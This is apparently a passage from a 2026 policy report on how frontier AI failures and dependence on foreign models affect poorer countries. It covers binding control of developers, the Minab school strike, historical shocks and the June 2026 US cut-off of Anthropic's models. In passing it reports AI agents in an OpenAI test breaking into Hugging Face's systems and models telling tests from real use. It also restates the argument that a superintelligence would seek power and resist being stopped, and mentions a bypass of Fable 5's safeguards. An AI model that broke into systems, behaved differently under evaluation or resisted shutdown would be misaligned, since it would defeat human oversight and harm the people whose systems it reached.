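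Critics object that the more a country adopts AI, the more damage a failure can do there. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock files and demand payment, hit several ministries. The attackers did not need generative AI, but the attack shows what can happen once a state relies on its computers. Adoption also ties a country to its suppliers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warns in a UN statement that where skills and institutions are missing, AI can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind".

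The World Bank accepts that dependence is a risk and advises countries to buy from several suppliers in different countries. The systems should be compatible enough that a government can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The Bank's examples to follow are India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, payment networks that let many banks and apps share one underlying system. Contracts should let governments move their data to another provider. Governments could also fall back on open models run on shared regional computers, and could run small models on their own machines.

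This is a good reply to the worry about losing service, at least for governments that can afford the engineers. It does less to reduce exposure to attacks, since an attacker can still disable a ministry's computers if it has three suppliers. The World Bank also concedes that mixing suppliers can cause technical problems and subject a country to conflicting foreign rules. The supply of open models may not last, because their share of notable new models has been falling since 2020.

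## The view that safety must be secured where models are built

Some people think that safety must be secured where frontier models are built. They argue that the worst failures, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, would reach every country, and that nothing Kenya or Norway does at home could stop one. A government can spread its contracts over three suppliers and run small models on its own machines, and still have no defence against a pathogen that someone designs with a fourth company's model. In their view, binding control of frontier developers would therefore best protect countries that have none of their own.

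The argument about loss of control usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates the reasoning that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, so a superintelligent system would probably seek both, whatever its makers intended, and would resist anyone who could stop it. It would have no reason to stay within one country's borders. This is a prediction, and weaker systems are poor evidence for it. For example, people managed to halt the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

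For pandemics, there is better evidence that the developer is the right place to act. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Malawi's government can't add such safeguards to a model that runs on an American company's servers. Proponents want binding rules because the companies added these safeguards by choice, and most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. But a law that requires testing doesn't ensure that the tests are good, and Bengio and colleagues also found that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

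### Who wants binding control

Some of the most prominent supporters of this view lead rich countries without frontier developers. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies with arms manufacturers after Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly warned about the speed of development. Støre argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Days later, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal for mandatory testing that the presidents of Kenya and South Africa also signed. Støre wants development to go no faster than people can control, and Stubb wants people "in the driver's seat", according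 to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Partnership on AI head Rebecca Finlay similarly argue in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that companies should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

Yoshua Bengio provides scientific support for this view, writing in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that the pace of progress "raises daunting challenges". The report doesn't recommend policies, but the UN panel he co-chairs has called for guardrails on frontier models.

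Researchers who consider the risk of extinction high want more than testing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty based on the judgement that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". It would prevent anyone from creating superintelligence until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment.

Sceptics doubt that the United States or China would ever agree to a pause. They point out that shortly after the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the sceptics' assumption that a pause must go against a state's own interest. It also cites polling in which 64% of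 Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, so foreign governments that want a pause have potential allies among American voters.

A country without a frontier developer might want a pause more than a developer country does. Suppose a race to superintelligence would make the developer country 50% richer and the other country 5% richer if it went well, but both would lose everything if it went badly. On average, the developer country gains from racing if the chance of disaster is below about 33%, while the other country gains only if it is below about 5%. At a risk of 10%, the two would disagree about racing even if they trusted the same scientists. These figures are illustrative, but the disagreement can arise whenever countries share the danger more equally than the gains.

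### Levers for countries that look like bystanders

Wanting control is easier than getting it. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, look for ways in which countries of the global South could help prevent an AI catastrophe. Cecil Abungu also co-wrote the later paper on the six harms that highly capable AI could do there. The three researchers identify five levers:

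| Lever | Countries | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| State supercomputers | India | Make users report large training runs and pause them if a model shows dangerous abilities |
| Data centres that foreign companies use | India, Brazil, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, South Africa | Inspect them at random and fine companies that fail to report training runs |
| Workers who label data and rate answers | Kenya, Uganda, India | Raise wages and taxes so that training costs more |
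| Developers who alter open-weight models | India, Singapore | Require risk assessments, and official approval for the riskiest models |
| Treaty negotiations | Coalitions of countries | Bargain over the rules and how institutions apply them |

Countries without frontier developers have so far had little supercomputing capacity through which to influence AI safety. By 2023, India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and the fastest, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Abungu, Malonza and Adan thought it fairly likely that some countries in the global South would be able to train highly capable AI, but India still has no frontier developer.

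Data centres have spread, but hosting them gives a government less power than it seems to. The 2023 paper took 10 megawatts as the minimum for training the most capable models, which is probably far too low today. India may meet a higher threshold, since Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt there. But a company facing inspections in India can train its model in Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-4. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that a ban has to be international because developers can usually get around a local one by moving. Abungu and his co-authors accept that American regulation would be the main restraint. Host countries could still make American rules harder to escape if the United States adopted any.

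The labour lever looks weakest. It depends on developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more like them. The outsourcing firm Sama reportedly paid its Kenyan data labellers about $13 to $16 a day. If a developer employed 10,000 workers for 250 days a year at $16 a day, doubling their pay would cost another $40 million, about 0.005% of what the largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Abungu, Malonza and Adan concede that companies may simply pay more, and that other methods, including feedback from AI, might replace human feedback. Slowing frontier AI is not a good reason to raise these workers' pay, though there are others. A larger cost increase could even backfire, because human feedback is one of the ways developers make models refuse harmful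 requests.

The worry about open-weight models has held up better than the proposed remedy. In 2023 Meta was the main supplier, and imitations of leading chatbots often copied their style better than their abilities. Several Chinese companies now release strong open models, so more people can alter a capable one. But Singapore's rules would bind only developers in Singapore, and anyone elsewhere can download the same model. The researchers also admit that their proposals need well-resourced regulators, which many of these countries lack.

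The case for using diplomacy has held up best. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. In November 2026, Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged governments there to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). So far, these efforts have influenced the diplomatic agenda but have not required any frontier developer to change what it does.

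The historical precedents are also less encouraging than Abungu, Malonza and Adan suggest. India and its allies got the 2015 Paris climate agreement to ask more of rich countries than of poor ones. In 2001, African countries and others won recognition at the World Trade Organization of their right to override drug patents to protect public health. Both were real victories, but they mostly gave poorer countries more freedom to act, whereas controlling frontier developers requires getting the United States and China to accept limits on their own freedom. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer match. Non-aligned countries pushed for a fairer review process, but the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises still have their weapons.

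A coalition could also push for weaker rules. The 2023 paper warns that this might happen if governments came to see highly capable AI as essential to their countries' development. Indermit Gill's advice to leave worries about doom to rich countries could encourage such a push, although the small models the World Bank recommends would work well even under strict rules for frontier models.

Some leaders now want to use access to their markets as another source of leverage. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wants companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they may sell in a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants a buyer's power to shut off a model to be "a condition of the sale". A shut-off would help if a model malfunctioned inside a Barbadian bank, but it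 would do nothing about a pandemic that began elsewhere. Companies could also do without Barbados as a customer much more easily than the European Union, or India and Brazil together, so this leverage depends on large markets acting jointly.

### Whether shared catastrophe makes distribution irrelevant

If an AI failure caused human extinction, it would be pointless to ask which countries would suffer most. Exposure and vulnerability would both be 100% everywhere, and a rich country's hospitals and savings would not change the outcome.

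The inference fails for any disaster with survivors. Suppose an engineered virus infects half the population of two countries. In one, hospitals have oxygen and vaccines arrive within months, and 1% of infected people die. In the other, 10% die. Neither country is spared, but the first loses 0.5% of its people and the second loses 5%. The gap could widen afterwards. If shipping stopped, a country that grows its own food would have time to recover, while an island that imports most of its food might have only weeks. A government that people trust may be able to ration the remaining food, while elsewhere armed groups may seize it.

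Countries have had unequal access to HIV medicine. The 2001 declaration on drug patents mainly helped countries that could manufacture generic drugs. As Abungu, Malonza and Adan recount, countries that could not make them had to wait until August 2003 for the World Trade Organization to let them import generics made under compulsory licences.

Disasters with survivors are also probably much more likely than extinction. Even the disaster that forecasters considered in tournaments, in which 800 million people die, would leave about nine in ten people alive. Someone who counts the people extinction would prevent from being born could still reasonably give it the most weight. That would justify putting prevention first, but a poor country would still lose just as much in a lesser disaster.

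Local preparation is therefore still useful, because it can greatly reduce the number of deaths from an engineered pandemic even if it may not stop one from starting. Control also needs some expertise outside the developer countries, because a government without its own specialists has to rely on others to judge whether a model is safe. Tan (谭, 2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* that Mottley made a similar point in Bridgetown, arguing that a country unable to understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people. A small country can usually join a call for control and stock its clinics too, because joining takes few resources.

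### Whether control would freeze the present hierarchy

Critics worry that control by a few states would make the present order permanent. The draft treaty on superintelligence, for example, treats a deal between the United States and China as enough to bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work, with economic sanctions if necessary. India or Brazil could then face punishment for trying to catch up, while the two leading countries kept their chips, researchers and existing models.

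Supporters reply that an uncontrolled race would entrench the hierarchy more firmly. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that only well-resourced states with AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build the first superintelligence, which might determine the future of state power. Brazil would not win that race. It would face a far stronger United States or China if the race went well for the winner, and could be destroyed along with everyone else if it went badly.

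This is a strong reply when the proposal is to stop everyone from building superintelligence, because the countries closest to building it would lose the most. It is weaker when the proposal is a licensing system. If OpenAI and Alibaba could obtain licences and a new Indian company could not, the leaders would keep advancing and the rules would mainly hold back their rivals. Countries without frontier developers should therefore check whether a proposed rule restricts the companies already at the frontier before they help to enforce it.

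Control could also take away the open-weight models that poorer countries might fall back on if a foreign supplier cut them off. People can strip the safeguards from these models, so a serious control regime would probably have to restrict the most capable ones. It could leave small models unrestricted, such as those that diagnose crop disease on a farmer's phone.

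## Does using less AI protect a country?

A country that can't control frontier models, and might lose access to open-weight ones, could try to stay safe by using little AI. This protects it against some failures, but not against those that reach people through their bank, their employer's foreign customers, a virus or a missile.

### Two invented countries

The two quantities defined earlier give the share of its income that a country loses in a failure:

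share of income lost = exposure × vulnerability

Take a rich country that relies heavily on digital systems and a poor one that doesn't. The figures are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Exposure | 90% | 30% |
| Vulnerability | 2% | 10% |
| Share of income lost | 1.8% | 3% |
| Loss per head | $1,080 | $90 |

Country B has a third of A's exposure, so it loses a larger share than A once its vulnerability exceeds 6%, which is three times A's. At 6%, B loses 30% × 6% = 1.8%, the same share as A. In dollars per head, A always loses more, because B would lose only $900 even if the failure destroyed everything it reached there.

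Which country suffers most therefore depends on the measure. A's total loss in dollars is larger unless B has more than 12 times as many people, but B loses a larger share of its income. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who has twice as much money. On that assumption, losing $90 in B hurts as much as losing $1,800 in A. The share of income is the better guide to hardship, though it can still understate the harm to families who have nothing left to cut. If a failure kills people, deaths per head matter more than either measure.

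Using less AI reduces only the part of a country's exposure that comes from using AI. Suppose 10 of B's 30 percentage points come from its own use and the other 20 come by other routes. If B gave up AI entirely, it would lose 2% of its income instead of 3%, which is still a larger share than A would lose.

Many countries use little AI. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the figure is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7% in low-income ones. The gap is even wider for whole populations, because a smaller share of people in poor countries is online.

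The gap in AI use between countries is smaller among businesses. On average, about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. That survey covered only formal businesses, and more than half of workers in poorer countries work for themselves. Still, low use looks temporary in middle-income countries, so any protection it gives them will probably shrink.

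### How failures reach people who don't use AI

Attackers can use a frontier model against software that contains no AI. PHP, the programming language behind most websites, needed emergency repairs in October 2026 after researchers using AI models found critical flaws in it. A ministry with an old web server is exposed even if its staff don't use AI. The World Bank warns that attackers with AI can exploit ageing computer systems where nobody can detect an intrusion, and both problems are more common in poor countries.

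Some evidence suggests that better cyber defences help an economy grow. *Who Gains from Cybersecurity Preparedness* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and Mei Zahav, 2026) compared five economic sectors across 178 countries. Where a country was one standard deviation better prepared, the sectors most vulnerable to cyberattack grew about 1 to 2 percentage points a year faster than its less exposed sectors. Because the comparison is between sectors of the same country, it isn't distorted by national advantages that help every business equally, such as good courts. But a government that is good at cybersecurity may also be good at other things that digital businesses need. The association was slightly stronger in high-income countries, so the same preparation may achieve a little less in poor ones.

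An engineered disease could spread just as easily in a country where hardly anyone uses AI. The number of people it infected would depend on travel and crowding, and how many of them died would depend on vaccines and clinics.

Financial and trade shocks also cross borders, whatever technology a country uses. According to the World Bank, developing countries sell most of their exports to a few major economies. If sales to rich countries make up a fifth of a country's output, and a failure abroad makes those customers buy 10% less, the country loses 2% of its output even though all its own computers still work. Something similar happened in the spring of 2020, when foreign clothing brands cancelled or suspended about $3 billion of orders from factories in Bangladesh. A country could reduce this exposure by trading less, but that would make it poorer even in years without a shock.

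#### Jobs that depend on foreign customers

One country's use of AI can also hurt people in a country that has adopted none by eliminating export jobs there, although these job losses are not a frontier AI failure.

By the usual measure, jobs in poorer countries are less exposed to automation by AI. Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. It could make another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries more productive, close to the 18.7% the World Bank (2026) gives for high-income countries in its announcement of the report. These figures estimate the share of jobs suited to AI, not how many will disappear.

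Poorer countries could still be hurt as much as rich ones, or more, despite the threefold gap in the share of jobs at risk. Suppose the same fraction of these jobs disappears everywhere, and a displaced worker in a rich country loses 25% of a year's income after unemployment benefits. The average loss across all workers would be the same in both groups of countries if a displaced worker in a poorer country lost about 79%. A loss that large is plausible for someone without unemployment insurance, which few people in developing countries have. The jobs at risk are also among the better ones. Services that depend on specialised knowledge provide a growing share of middle-class work in developing countries, so losing them would do more damage than the 4.5% figure suggests.

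So far the damage seems limited. After generative AI arrived, employers in India advertised fewer of the white-collar jobs most open to automation, and entry-level workers were hit hardest. But the World Bank also found that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. This growth is only mildly reassuring, because advertised vacancies can fall well before employment does.

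#### War

A foreign military can use AI against people who have none. War can also damage computers that other countries rely on. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) describes Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which she calls the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The centres serve customers from many countries, including some that were not involved in the war. In March 2026, Iran also named 18 technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, as legitimate targets.

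Using less AI helps against this second danger, because a government that keeps nothing in a foreign data centre loses nothing when a drone hits the centre. It does not protect people from a foreign military's weapons.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. There is no final death toll. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent.

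The American military was choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Maven included Anthropic's model Claude, but accounts of what Claude did differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) describes Claude and other AI tools as generating targets, ranking them and helping match weapons to them. The difference matters because a tool that proposes targets is closer to the decision to fire than one that summarises documents.

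#### What the parties have said

The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and the American government has not directly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated information about the target. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists three causes from the unreleased review: old intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline overstates AI's role compared with that list.

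A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and was not damaged by an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The mission's conclusion about the point of impact is compatible with the officials' account, since someone can aim precisely at a building while being wrong about what it is.

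Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that his company doesn't know exactly how the military used its models, but that he thought the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". As The Next Web observes, it is hard to see how he could know that without knowing how the models were used. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

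#### What nobody has established

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They think the site was on a list of targets that analysts had compiled over decades, and that reviewers missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures. A simple internet search could have revealed the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not share data.

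However, EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Both accounts could be true if Maven took the site from the old list. It is unclear whether Claude processed any information about the school, how closely anyone reviewed the recommendation, and whether the military would have struck the school that day without AI.

AI may have contributed mainly by speeding up the strikes. The 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours averaged one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. If old data made one target in 500 a mistake, a campaign against 100 targets would probably contain no such error, while one against 13,000 would contain about 26. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor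 that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing military tasks.

Evidence from other wars doesn't settle the matter. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. That harm increased after AI was introduced, but the American government also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the increase may have had little to do with AI.

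If investigators find that Maven or Claude helped put the school on the target list, Minab will be a case of AI contributing to deaths in a country that neither built nor bought the system. If they find that old intelligence alone was to blame, it will be a human failure in an AI-assisted campaign. Either way, Iran's level of AI use made no difference to whether the missile hit the school.

### What earlier shocks show

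No frontier AI failure has yet done enough damage across countries to test the calculation properly, but a pandemic, a faulty software update and a cyberattack can each test part of it.

#### COVID-19

The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without it. They were divided among income groups as follows (the population shares are approximate):

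| Countries | Share of world population | Share of excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 16% | 15% |
| Upper-middle-income | 32% | 28% |
| Lower-middle-income | 43% | 53% |
| Low-income | 9% | 4% |

The poorest countries had the fewest deaths relative to their populations, even though their health systems are weak. This may be partly an error, because many low-income countries don't record most deaths and the estimates for them rely on modelling. India alone accounts for nearly a third of the world total, and its government disputes the figure.

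Age explains much of the rest. In a 2022 review of infection studies, the economist Andrew Levin and colleagues found that an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in a rich country. But developing countries have far more young people, whom the virus rarely killed, so about 0.5% of infected people died in both groups of countries.

Covid-19 vaccines reached poor countries late. At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccinating 40% of people in every country by then, the World Health Organization's target, would have saved nearly 600,000 more lives.

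In an engineered pandemic, vaccines would probably again reach poor countries late, and people there would probably again face double the risk of death at a given age. But having a young population, which kept death rates down in these countries in 2020 and 2021, might not protect them again. The 1918 influenza killed many healthy young adults, and a pathogen that someone designed with an AI model could do the same.

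#### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many of the failed machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. This is about $16 for each American, or 0.02% of the country's yearly output.

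Neither estimate breaks down losses by country income, so it is unclear whether poor countries lost a larger share in the outage. But the outage does suggest that low use can protect a country. CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations that can pay for its product, and places with few customers had few crashes. China's airlines and banks, which mostly don't use CrowdStrike, kept working.

A frontier model that runs inside thousands of companies could fail in all of them at once and in the same way, and countries that didn't use it would again escape most of the direct damage. But recovery might be harder than it was after the CrowdStrike failure. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and engineers knew what to delete, though they often had to repair computers one at a time. An attacker using AI could hide the cause and switch methods when the first stopped working. The attacker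 could also target software that poor countries do use.

#### NotPetya

The 2017 NotPetya attack most resembles the example of countries A and B. Russian military hackers put destructive code into an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian companies used to file taxes. The code wiped computers and spread by itself through company networks to other countries.

The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion, much of it at multinational companies such as the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx. Ukrainian officials put their country's loss at about 0.5% of its output, or roughly $560 million. Ukraine, then a lower-middle-income country, bore about 6% of the cost in dollars. But even if all the other damage had fallen on the United States and the European Union, they would have lost about 0.03% of their combined output, less than a tenth of the proportion Ukraine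 lost.

This comparison overstates how badly a typical poor country would be hit, because the attackers were targeting Ukraine. An attack aimed at American banks might hardly affect Malawi. But other countries could be attacked the same way, since the attackers got in through an ordinary tax program and no one in Ukraine had to use anything advanced. The damage was worse because old systems hadn't been updated, even though Microsoft had fixed one of the main flaws three months earlier. A frontier model could also let people without a military's resources carry out such an attack, although defenders can use the same models to find flaws first.

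Being offline saved one important computer during a cyberattack. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost almost all the servers that controlled access to its network, but one in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack, as the journalist Andy Greenberg recounts. Maersk used that server's data to rebuild its network. Ghana's unreliable electricity protected the server that day, but on most other days it does the country serious harm.

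### Failures that low use does protect against

Using little AI protects a country best when the harm comes from a model used inside it. A clinic without an AI translation tool can't receive a dangerous translation from one, although it may still need an interpreter. When Anthropic had to suspend two models in June 2026, a ministry that had never used them lost nothing. An agent with no access to a country's payment system can't mistakenly pay the wrong people through it. A country that halves its use of AI roughly halves its expected loss from such failures.

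Using less AI gives a country less protection when people elsewhere lose control of AI agents. During OpenAI's test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not invited them. A country can decide which agents to let in, but it also needs defences against agents that enter without permission.

A country's exposure to cyberattacks depends more on how many connected computers it has than on how much AI it uses. The two often go together, but a government can collect taxes, pay pensions and run the power grid by computer while hardly using AI. The country would then have most of the exposure and few of AI's benefits. Keeping paper records, cash and manual controls as backups would protect it more than banning chatbots.

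Avoiding AI can even increase vulnerability. Security teams use models to find flaws before attackers do, and Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, which AI can help with, might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. In the earlier example, country B cut its exposure to 20% and its loss to 2% of income by giving up AI. If its engineers then lacked the tools to repair the damage from an attack, and its vulnerability rose from 10% to 15%, its loss would return to 3%, and B would have given up the benefits of AI without reducing its loss.

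## What dependence on foreign models adds to the harm

A country that uses AI to defend its computers usually gets it from a company in the United States or China. This dependence creates three dangers. The supplier or its government can withdraw the model, a fault in one popular model can affect all its users at once, and the country usually can't inspect or correct a faulty model.

The damage from a model's withdrawal depends on how much work relies on it, how badly that work suffers without it and how long the gap lasts. Suppose a tenth of a country's output relies on one foreign model, and that part of the economy produces a fifth less without it. Losing the model for 19 days would reduce the year's output by about 0.1%, and losing it for a full year would reduce it by 2%. Most users can therefore tolerate a short gap, though a security team that loses its best tool during an attack cannot.

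A shared fault is dangerous because it overwhelms the people who repair it. Suppose ten government agencies use AI, and each has a 5% chance a year of a serious model failure. The average is one agency failure every two years, whether or not they share a model. If they use ten unrelated models, the chance that three or more agencies fail in the same year is only about 1%. If they all use the same model, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail together, and a country with enough engineers to repair two agencies' systems at a time would leave eight agencies waiting.

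Being unable to inspect or correct a model mostly makes failures last longer. An agency may not notice that its model gives bad answers, and once it does, it can only complain to the developer and wait.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix their own code before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of these countries, citing the Financial Times. Eight are in Europe, and the other six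 are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. The list is incomplete, but India is the only country on it that isn't rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

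On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person (News Times, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the rule covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

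The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. The company later tested several weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the one attack demonstration in the report.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

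On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 the same day, but at the government's request it first gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says this arrangement should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the model from foreign partners and cyber defenders who needed it.

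Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, writing in a post that "A license is no longer required" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. OpenAI began widening its preview internationally (Politis, *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*), then released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (The Next Web, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off*, 2026).

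Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's release after government testing. A White House official disputed this, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", and cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which bars mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department still imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law.

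### What users abroad lost

The documented harm to foreign users is slight. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic shut it off, so few businesses or ministries could have come to rely on it, and any that had could go back to an older model. One customer with employees in Canada sued the US government, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's legal authority. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for Euronews that the European Commission was assessing the effect on EU users. Neither the lawsuit nor the assessment shows that a hospital or power company abroad suffered damage.

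The best-documented case is ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which probably lost an offer of access to Mythos Preview rather than access it already had. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, writes that ENISA was cut off while two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the model. But The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that Anthropic had only offered ENISA access, after months of negotiation. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how European officials had to negotiate with the White House to get the offer back.

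*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had access to the model by 10 September. That was three months after the model's release and ten weeks after the controls ended. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that a model with similar hacking skills becomes available for anyone to download after six to seven months. If that estimate holds for Mythos 5, ENISA spent almost half of its possible head start waiting. OpenAI had given ENISA a different security model in the meantime, so it was not defenceless.

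Most countries had no head start to lose. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced security tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members. People elsewhere still benefit when those members repair widely used software. Anthropic estimates that, for most members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disputes European politicians' claim that the episode was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, and the facts mostly support him. The directive covered foreigners of every nationality, a security report prompted it, and Americans lost access too. But a country that depends on a model loses access whatever the motive, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back.

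Americans also lost access, and the disruption at home may have helped end the suspension quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers, and the US government would then have less reason to lift it.

### Whether it could happen again

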